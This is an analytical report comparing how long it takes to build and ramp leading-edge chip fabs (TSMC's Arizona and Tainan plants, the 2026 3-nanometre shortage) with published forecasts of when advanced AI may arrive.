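# How Fast Chip Factories Can Be Built, Compared with How Soon Advanced AI May Arrive

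## What it takes to add chip capacity, and what an AI timeline is

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Very few fabs can make the chips that train and run today's artificial intelligence (AI). McKinsey Global Institute counts three companies worldwide that produce leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest manufacturing processes. Two of them, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, run the only plants that make such chips at scale for other firms. Engineers call the newest processes 5, 3 and 2 nanometre, though the names no longer correspond to any physical length.

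Governments and companies want more of these factories, in more countries. McKinsey Global Institute expects about $1 trillion of investment in chips through 2030. But a fab takes years to plan, build and bring to full output, and AI may change a great deal in that time. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research as early as 2027, while others expect broadly human-level AI near the middle of the century.

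If advanced AI arrives on the early dates, the chips that determine who leads in AI will come from fabs that are already running or nearly finished. If it arrives on the late dates, a country without leading-edge fabs still has time to build some. How to assess subsidies, export controls and the military risk around Taiwan, where so much of the production is located, therefore depends on which dates are right.

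### From wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks; Nvidia sells the best-known ones. The accelerator's main part, the logic chip, is made on a wafer 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch material away, implant ions, heat the wafer, clean it and polish it flat. They repeat this cycle for each layer, which takes hundreds of steps in total. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A wafer of these advanced chips typically spends three months or more in the fab.

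The number of working processors per wafer depends on their size and on yield, the share of chips on the wafer that work. A large AI processor can cover about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Around 65 of them fit on a wafer, allowing for space lost at the curved edge. Raising the yield from 50 to 80 percent increases the number that work from about 32 to 52, so a factory can produce more chips from the same number of wafers.

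A logic chip is of little use alone, because an AI model needs a lot of data stored close to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds this data in stacks of vertically connected memory chips beside the processor. HBM comes from memory fabs, which are separate factories with their own equipment, so a new logic fab does not add to the supply. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all HBM.

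Once the chips have been tested and cut apart, another plant joins processor and memory into one finished accelerator, a step called advanced packaging. Specialised assembly firms do much of the chip industry's ordinary packaging, but AI accelerators need fine wiring between the parts, and TSMC does a large share of this advanced packaging itself. The accelerators then go onto boards and into servers with networking, power supplies and cooling. Finally, the servers go into a data centre, which needs a building and an electricity connection. A chip adds to compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, only once it is running there.

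The chain delivers no more than its scarcest link allows. Suppose that in a year the industry makes L working logic chips and H stacks of HBM, and has packaging capacity for P accelerators. If each accelerator needs l logic chips and h stacks, the number of finished accelerators is

A = min(L/l, H/h, P).

Doubling logic output (L) doesn't increase the supply of AI chips while memory or packaging is the smallest term, so a newly announced logic fab won't necessarily lead to more AI chips. The same formula applies downstream, where finished accelerators can sit unused for lack of servers, power or a building.

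### The stages of adding a fab

Before construction, the company chooses a site with enough water, electricity and skilled labour nearby, designs the plant and applies for permits. Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, the production space where filters remove almost all dust and the floor must isolate the machines from vibration. Next, the company installs the tools, which cost more than the building. In McKinsey Global Institute's cost model for a 28-nanometre fab, equipment makes up roughly 35 percent of the lifetime cost of a wafer and construction 10 to 15 percent. Companies order the tools long before the cleanroom is ready, since a late one can delay the opening of a finished building.

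Once the tools are installed, engineers have to qualify them by running test wafers, adjusting each step and showing customers that chips from the new line meet the specification. The ramp begins after the fab produces its first wafers for sale, and lasts until output and yield, the share of chips that work, reach their planned levels. Both start low, and the shortfalls multiply. For example, if a newly opened fab with a planned yield of 80 percent starts 30 percent of its planned wafers and half the chips work, it delivers only about 19 percent of the planned number of working chips.

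Published construction times therefore depend on which stages they count. McKinsey Global Institute gives 12 to 16 months from the start of construction to initial production in mainland China and Taiwan, and 24 months or more in the United States and Europe. Those figures exclude design and permits beforehand and the production ramp afterward. The accompanying analysis concerns a 28-nanometre plant, which needs no EUV machines. McKinsey says permits add only a few months, because fab construction is modular and the paperwork can be done alongside it. Shorter working hours and stricter regulation in the West account for more of the regional difference, and the regulation can require designs that are more expensive and slower to build. Nearby suppliers of gases, chemicals and spare parts also shorten the ramp.

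For the comparison with AI, the useful measure is lead time: the time from the decision to add something to its useful output.

### Three ways to get more AI chips

Building a new fab is the slowest way to get more AI chips. The quickest is to switch wafers from other products to AI chips. A leading-edge fab that makes phone processors can make AI processors on the same machines if both use the same process and the new design is ready. The first extra chips come out about one production cycle later, which means months. But the total number of wafers stays the same, so other customers get fewer, and AI chip output stops growing this way once there are no more phone or laptop wafers to switch.

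A company can also re-equip a fab it already has, either by putting new tools in unused cleanroom space or by replacing the machines of an older process with those of a newer one. It then doesn't need a new site or shell, but it still has to wait for machines and go through qualification and the ramp. If it converts an old line, it also loses that line's output while the work goes on. McKinsey Global Institute points out that the leading producers in Taiwan and South Korea build a fab when its process is new and keep running that process for years after the frontier has moved on, using machines whose cost they have largely written off. Converting such a line means giving up a profitable business.

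New construction is the only one of the three that can keep adding capacity once the spare wafers and floor space are used up. It is also the only one open to a country that has no leading-edge fabs.

### The chips already installed

A fab adds to yearly output. What an AI company trains its models on is the stock: all the accelerators now working in data centres, including those from earlier years. If S is the stock at the start of a year, F the year's new chips and w the share of old chips that wear out or go out of use, the stock a year later is

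(1 − w)S + F.

How much a new fab changes this depends heavily on how fast output has been growing. Consider two invented cases, each with a new fab that raises one year's output by 10 percent. In the first, output has been flat and chips last five years, so the stock equals five years of production. The extra chips add 2 percent to it. In the second, output has doubled every year and nothing has worn out, so the latest year's chips make up half of everything installed. The same fab now adds 5 percent. Rapid growth thus helps latecomers, because it shrinks the weight of what the leader bought earlier, though even here the first year of a sizeable new fab moves the total by a few percent. (Counting chips also understates the effect somewhat, since newer ones are faster.)

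The same distinction applies when a fab closes. Yearly output falls, but the accelerators already in data centres keep working.

### What an AI timeline measures

An AI timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability, though people often leave the level unstated. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists some of the events the term can refer to: the arrival of a system with particular abilities, some effect on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These may be years apart. Even a small change of wording can matter. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, notes that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers' dates for AI outperforming people at all tasks were inconsistent with their dates for the automation of jobs. The respondents may have imagined that people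 would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that a machine could do but nobody would want it to, or they may not have thought the questions through.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the shortest of the prominent forecasts. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives two forecasters' median dates, by which each thinks the Automated Coder is as likely as not to have arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

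*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the dates slightly closer. Its simplest method is easy to reproduce. It uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put u at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the value for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three derive from surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, gives 15 months and late 2027. Shortening the doubling time by six weeks therefore brings the milestone forward by half a year. The surveys rely on how much faster people feel, which is unreliable, and the three suspect that the employees overestimate.

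A newer edition, published on 10 November, made a much larger revision. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

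All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This milestone is more demanding than the coder. It is reached when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts rely mostly on METR's estimate, which covers one company and has a wide range, and the authors say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

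Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. The writer Ramez Naam raises a deeper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finishes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements predicts. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and each could be right about the one it describes.

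The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, whom it calls superforecasters, gives much later dates. Its panel forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), strictly defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it comes before 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

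That result is conditional. Taking half of 80 percent gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because medians across a group don't strictly multiply.

Still, the panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It answered between 20 April and 11 May, months before METR's estimate. Experts and superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours for the length of software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Todd is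 on the panel and counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. These errors make 2050 look more like a late estimate than a central one, although being wrong about benchmarks over 18 months doesn't mean the panel is wrong about every office occupation over 25 years.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls in between. Its question asks when the first general AI system will be devised. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces the test, in which a single unified system must meet several criteria, beginning with a two-hour conversation in which judges try hard to tell it from a human. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was July 2032, and the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041.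 The median was September 2032 on a page that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 by July 2026. It has hardly moved, even though the field is changing fast. All these values predate the November revisions elsewhere.

For chip factories, the choice of milestone can matter more than the choice of forecaster. One company could develop a Superhuman AI Researcher on the accelerators it already has. Running AI that does office work across a whole economy would take far more accelerators, which have yet to be made, no matter when the first such system arrives. The forecasts also rest on different political assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An agreement to do so would lengthen the timeline while factory construction continued, so factories that would otherwise have opened too late might open in time.

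### Comparing the two speeds

Let B be the time to build a fab, from the decision to the first wafers; R the time to ramp it; and I the time to turn its chips into working AI systems, which takes in packaging, servers, installation and the training that follows. Their sum is the total delay. With T for the AI timeline, capacity decided on today can matter if

B + R + I < T.

T is the time until a stated milestone, so the same fab can be too late for an automated AI researcher but in good time for AI that does most office work. Since nobody knows T, the question is how likely it is that T exceeds the total delay. For a fab already under construction, the time since the decision is subtracted from that delay. For wafers that move from phones to AI, B and R are close to zero.

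The inequality is a little too strict in one respect, because a fab sells some chips during its ramp and those can count before R is over. It is too generous in another, because a fab that finishes just before the milestone has added very little to the stock of chips. A country that hopes to change who leads needs several years of full output, or several fabs.

T also depends partly on chips. The AI Futures Project's model takes compute growth as an input, but the project notes in the August edition that the model leaves out any unprecedented speed-up in chip production once AI begins to take over research. Software that makes better use of existing chips shortens T without changing B, R or I. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 to this kind of improvement.

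## TSMC in Arizona and in Taiwan: how long one factory takes

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, provides real values for B, the time to build a fab, and R, the time to ramp up its production, in a country where the company had never made leading-edge chips. The first fab there took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production, and its output was still rising a year and a half later.

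### The first Arizona fab

On 15 May 2020, TSMC announced that it would build a fab in Arizona for its 5-nanometre process, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC 2020). It planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024, and to spend about $12 billion by 2029. If the fab made only large AI processors, it could produce about a million working ones a month, assuming an 80 percent yield, or 52 per wafer.

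Construction began in April 2021. By July 2023 the building was ready for its machines, but the area had too few workers with the expertise to install them, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told analysts, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. He delayed production to 2025. TSMC also sent hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan, Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. A large new fab can have 2,000 process tools to install, with an average of 50 connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest. Workers in Phoenix also struggled with safety and management problems, Fortune (2024) reported, and TSMC did not reach an agreement with the construction unions until late 2023.

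C.C. Wei, the chief executive, gave other reasons for the delay at a Taiwanese university in January 2025. He said that every step in Arizona required a permit, and that even with the permit the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). There were also few local regulations for building a chip plant, so TSMC paid experts to work with the local government, and they established 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million, as The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025) reported. Wei said the missing regulations and gaps in the local supply chain had both lengthened the schedule.

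The fab uses a 4-nanometre process, an improved version of the 5-nanometre one. Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. That was 42 to 44 months after construction began and 53 to 55 months after the announcement. It was earlier than Liu had feared and within the year that TSMC had named in 2020. Most of the four and a half years was therefore planned from the start, and the shortage of installers accounts for only part of it.

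Early yields in Arizona were higher than in Taiwan, according to Fortune. However, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the fab as still ramping in July 2026. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave a rule of thumb that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp. The ramp in Arizona fits that range, but construction took at least six months longer than the three-year upper limit.

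### The next fabs and the packaging plant

TSMC originally planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026, then delayed it to 2027 or 2028. The building was complete by January 2026. With American customers pressing for more chips, TSMC moved the start of mass production from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October, Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gave the current target as the third quarter of 2027. The fab will make 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC has produced in volume since late 2022.

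Construction of the third fab had started by January 2026, and its tools are due in September 2027, according to Chen. TSMC's earlier target was to make 2-nanometre chips there before the end of the decade, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. At the second fab, TSMC is allowing six months to a year between the arrival of tools and volume production. If the third needs the same, it will start volume production in 2028. The site for the fourth was being prepared in July 2026. That month TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said this would pay for probably four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants.

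AI processors made in Arizona also need advanced packaging, and in January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to start building its first American packaging plant. If that plant takes two to three years to build, as a fab does, it will open in 2028 or 2029, though packaging plants may be faster to build. Until then, Arizona's processors can become finished accelerators only if packaging plants elsewhere have spare capacity.

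### A new fab in Taiwan

In April 2026 Wei announced another 3-nanometre fab, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027. The building for the Arizona fab that will use the same process was already finished by then, but the Tainan fab is due to start production first.

The Tainan schedule leaves less than 15 months between announcement and production. By Wei's rule, that is too short to build a factory from nothing, so part of the building probably already existed or was under construction. The new fab joins a cluster of TSMC plants, where the company is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips. By October it was planning one more 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC can therefore open a fab in Taiwan soon after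 announcing it, but these dates don't show how much of that advantage comes from faster building and how much from work done before the announcement, for which averages over many fabs are a better guide.

### Why the published construction times differ

In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), VerWey (2021) calculated average build times for 635 fabs, counted in days from the start of construction to the start of production. His sample was every fab in an industry database that was built on a new site, began construction in 1990 or later, and was producing by 1 December 2020.

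Fabs took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654 and China at 701. The Americas, where most of the fabs are in the United States, took 736 days, and only Southeast Asia was slower.

These differences are modest, but American construction has slowed. Fabs in the United States took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 and China 675. The United States built only 22 fabs on new sites in the 2010s, so a few slow projects could have raised its average considerably. Larger factories don't explain the gap, because the United States built no fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, and Taiwan took only 731 days for fabs of that size. The sample stops at the end of 2020, so it omits slow projects from the late 2010s that were still unfinished, and the averages for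 that decade are probably a little too low.

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, reports a much wider gap. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, said a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while a very large one in Taiwan takes about 20, according to Semiconductor Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives 19 months for Taiwan.

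| Figure | Counting starts at | Counting ends at | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, 1990–2020 | Construction | Production | 21.5 months | 24 months (all the Americas) |
| VerWey, 2010s | Construction | Production | 21 months | 30 months |
| Exyte, from Semiconductor Digest | Permits and design | First wafers | About 20 months (one fab) | 38 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Construction | High-volume production | | 42–44 months |
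| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Announcement | High-volume production | | 53–55 months |

Much of the difference between Exyte's and VerWey's figures for the United States comes from when they start counting. Exyte includes permits and design, while VerWey counts from the start of construction. Exyte's figure is 38 months, and VerWey's for the 2010s is 30. The eight-month difference is a plausible time for the work before construction, but it is only a rough estimate because the two figures describe different sets of fabs.

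The same subtraction doesn't work for Taiwan, because Exyte's 20 months, which would include permits and design, is less than the 21 months VerWey found for construction alone. Exyte's figure is for a single American-owned fab, and TrendForce (2025) describes it as the time to construct the plant, so it may not include permits. Exyte's claim that the West takes twice as long therefore compares a general American figure with one fast Taiwanese project. In VerWey's averages for the 2010s, American fabs took 43 percent longer than Taiwanese ones.

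TSMC's experience is closer to Exyte's ratio. Measured from the start of construction, the first Arizona fab took twice as long as the average Taiwanese fab of the 2010s, which agrees with Wei's complaint. Some of the difference arises because high-volume production comes later than the first wafers, and a leading-edge fab is harder to build than most of the plants in the average.

### What money and law can shorten

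Governments can speed up permits. VerWey cites a White House report which found that some large projects needed 12 to 18 months to get permits under the Clean Air Act. Full environmental impact reviews, which federal law requires for major federal actions, took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. He warns that subsidies could make new fabs subject to these reviews. The subsidies can't have delayed the start of TSMC's first Arizona fab this way, because construction began before Congress passed them.

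Permits can also be written more flexibly. Intel's permit for a fab in Oregon approved changes in advance, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed level. Intel then made 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without applying for each one, which saved hundreds of business days. Singapore prepares industrial estates for chipmakers, with power and roads in place before a company arrives.

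Factories take longer to build in the United States partly because of permits and because construction crews don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can pay for night shifts if it can find the workers, but experienced crews are harder to find. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the people who build from them do it every day. That experience helped less in Phoenix. In Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, the president of United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese builder that works for TSMC, said his company had underestimated how long permits would take and how detailed blueprints had to be there.

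Other parts of the schedule depend less on money or law. The machines can't go in before the building is ready. During the ramp, engineers can test single steps quickly, but they see the full effect of a change on yield only when finished wafers come out, three months or more after the wafers went in. Even Japan, the fastest region in VerWey's data, averaged 19 months before production began. A company that also needs a new process must wait longer. Wei estimates that developing one, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

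With Wei's one to two years of ramp added to Exyte's figures, an American fab would reach its planned output 50 to 62 months after permitting and design begin. At the speed of Exyte's Taiwanese example, it would take 32 to 44 months. Better permits, night work and experienced crews could therefore save at most about 18 months, roughly a third of the total. For a fab that a company decides on at the end of 2026, that would move full output from 2031 or early 2032 to between August 2029 and August 2030. Even the faster fab would be too late to matter for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If general AI arrives around Metaculus' median of October 2032, the faster fab would have been at full output for two or three years, and the slower one for as little as eight months.

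### Whether the next American fabs will be faster

Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC had gained a lot of experience in Arizona and was much more confident there than a year earlier. The schedule offers some support for this. At the first fab, volume production began at least 14 months after the installation problems of July 2023. At the second, TSMC plans to go from the first tools to volume production within a year. The 18,000 rules now exist, and the site has people who have done this once. But the second fab hasn't met its schedule yet, and it also has the advantage of a process that will be nearly five years old when production starts.

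VerWey's data show a similar pattern for whole countries. China built 75 fabs on new sites in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average time to build one fell from 747 to 675 days. The United States built 55 in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s, and each took 38 percent longer on average. Practice can't be the only factor, because Taiwan's average rose from 610 to 703 days and then fell to 642 while the number of fabs it built hardly changed.

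TSMC's plans for a second American site show less sign of improvement. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reported that the company had applied for a tax break for a possible fab near College Station. Construction would start in 2027, commercial operation in 2031 and full operation in 2032. Commercial operation would therefore begin three to five years after the start of construction, compared with about three and a half years for the first fab in Phoenix. TSMC would pay for the buildings from 2027 to 2029 and spend about 65 percent of the tool budget in 2030. The company hasn't committed to the site, and it may be planning around expected demand rather than building as fast as it can. Still, the dates suggest that much of what TSMC learned in Phoenix may not carry over to a new location, where it again has to find workers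 and suppliers and get permits.

Terafab, the chip project that Elon Musk is developing with Tesla and SpaceX one county away, has a much faster schedule. According to Observer, Musk wants a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledges considerable uncertainty. The project was still new in April 2026, so it would go from announcement to volume production in roughly two and a half years, about half the time TSMC needed in Arizona. Asked about Terafab that month, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts". He was talking about a competitor, but TSMC's own record supports him. If Terafab does reach volume production in 2028, that would suggest TSMC's pace in Arizona was due more to its own methods and local difficulties than to a limit on how fast anyone can build.

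## The chip shortage of 2026: how fast the largest chipmaker can expand

TSMC is building in Taiwan, Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and it still can't keep up with orders. On TSMC's April 2026 call, Wei said he expected supply to stay very tight in 2027. One of the worst shortages is in 3-nanometre wafers.

### Why demand outran 3-nanometre capacity

When TSMC began selling 3-nanometre chips in 2023, most went into phones and personal computers, while AI accelerators were made with older processes. That changed in 2026, as Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. AMD had already moved to 3-nanometre chips, and Nvidia is now moving from its 4-nanometre Blackwell processors to a 3-nanometre generation called Rubin. Google's AI processors, called TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium3 now need 3-nanometre wafers too,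 as do the network switches and general-purpose processors that Nvidia puts in its Rubin servers.

TSMC hadn't built enough capacity to meet this demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. By Wei's rule that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, a fab begun in 2025 would open in 2027 or 2028 and reach full output between 2028 and 2030. Part of the shortage therefore comes from the two years or more in which TSMC limited its spending. The total delay, B + R + I, excludes those years because it starts at the decision to build.

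Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, including the processors and network chips that surround the accelerators. They project that this share will rise to 86 percent in 2027, and they expect TSMC to fall short of demand until at least early 2028. TSMC doesn't publish this breakdown, so the figures depend on SemiAnalysis's model. They are broadly consistent with TSMC's accounts, in which high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and smartphones brought in 22 percent.

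### Taking wafers from phones

Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones will use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Using 25 percent of those wafers for AI chips instead would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips.

The Rubin figure looks low. A quarter of the phone wafers is about 109,000, so the figure implies between six and seven Rubins per wafer. Each Rubin combines two large logic chips. At the earlier example's 52 working chips per wafer, one wafer would be enough for 26 Rubins. The estimate may be based on a much lower yield, or some of the wafers may be reserved for the other 3-nanometre chips in a Rubin server.

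Counting wafers avoids this problem. If AI takes just under 60 percent of the output, phones take at most a little over 40 percent. Total output is then at least 1.07 million wafers, of which AI uses at least 630,000. Another 109,000 wafers would increase AI's supply by no more than about 17 percent. If AI's share reaches 86 percent in 2027, taking every remaining wafer would increase its supply by only 16 percent.

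Phone makers may also give up fewer wafers than their total sales suggest. Expensive memory is raising the price of phones, and in March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by somewhat more than 10 percent. But Wei told analysts in April that the weakness was in cheaper phones and computers, while high-end phones continued to do better. Among phones, mainly the high-end ones contain 3-nanometre chips. Some phone makers are leaving the 3-nanometre process anyway, because they planned to move to 2 nanometres.

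The two accounts disagree about who decides. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC gives AI customers clear priority. Wei says that the company doesn't "play favorites".

### What TSMC is adding

From 2023 through 2025, TSMC spent $101 billion on buildings and equipment. At the start of 2026 it planned to spend $52 to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60 to $64 billion. It left the plan unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The midpoint of the July range, $62 billion, is 61 percent of its total spending over the previous three years.

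TSMC's board has approved about $146.6 billion of capital spending in four authorisations in 2026, EconoTimes reported in *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). The latest, on 10 November, was for $40.9 billion, about 48 percent of it for advanced-process tools. The four approvals total more than twice the company's planned spending for the year, so much of the money is probably for later years.

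Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice-president, told an industry conference that this was four to five times as many as the company normally builds at once, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). The count includes packaging plants, and TSMC may not have started work on all the plants. In February, suppliers estimated that TSMC was building or might begin up to ten plants in Taiwan that year, as 洪 reported in *台積電迎接AI大爆發 台灣投資建廠「馬力全開」*.

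Hou also said that TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need for 2026 had risen to 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level in the first quarter and 1.9 times by July. Suppliers who had prepared for the original forecast couldn't easily deliver almost twice as much within the same year, least of all ASML with its EUV machines. AsiaAI.FYI reports that the supply chain is running late because it lacks workers and tools. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, had told analysts seven weeks earlier that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans.

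TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity, and uses new buildings for the next process. It has now broken with that practice by scheduling four more 3-nanometre fabs. Adding Wei's one to two years of ramp-up to each fab's scheduled date gives a rough date for its full output.

| 3-nanometre fab | Volume production | Full output by Wei's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, announced April 2026 | First half of 2027 | First half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
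| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Tainan, announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 | First half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |

The Japanese fab will have a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year, according to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026). That is at most about 17 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026. Diverting a quarter of the phone wafers would provide fewer wafers, but three or four years sooner.

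Until the new fabs open, TSMC has to get more out of its existing buildings. Besides converting 5-nanometre tools, it is using spare capacity on its 7- and 5-nanometre lines to help with 3-nanometre production. It is also closing two old fabs, which work with smaller wafers, and will use the space for leading-edge production. It is upgrading older lines to 5 or 4 nanometres and sending some of their machines to its plant in Germany, as Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*.

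This has helped more than the slow pace of construction would suggest. The 3-nanometre process brought in 25 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33 percent in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* and TSMC's figures. Total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion, so 3-nanometre revenue rose by roughly 70 percent in half a year. Higher prices and lines that TSMC had already been fitting out may explain some of that increase, but none of the four new fabs had opened by then.

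The newer 2-nanometre process will also ease the shortage. Focus Taiwan reported that Wei expects 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Phone chips that move to the new process will free 3-nanometre wafers for other chips.

### Testing Wei's rule in Tainan

Wei announced the second of the new Tainan fabs on 15 October 2026. Volume production is due in the first half of 2028, 14 to 21 months after the announcement. By Wei's own rule, building a fab takes at least 24 months. For the schedule to fit that rule, construction must have begun by mid-2026, months before the announcement.

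The reports of the announcement give no starting date for construction. Tainan's city government promised to help TSMC obtain water and electricity and to speed up the construction paperwork, according to *台積電宣布台南蓋新廠* (2026), from 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. The city also described the fab as one that TSMC would build in the future. This suggests that construction had not begun by mid-October, although a city might describe an extension to a half-finished building in the same way.

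Another TSMC fab in Tainan shows what a new site involves. The company's construction team visited the mayor about it at the end of 2025. In February 2026 TSMC published its plans for an environmental review, which the project had to go through before the company and the city signed the land contract in June. Chang and Kao (2026) reported in *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion* that the company expected to start construction later in the year and finish in 2028. That fits Wei's figure of two to three years. TSMC announced the 3-nanometre fab eight months after publishing the plans for this one, but chips from that fab may be on sale before this one is complete.

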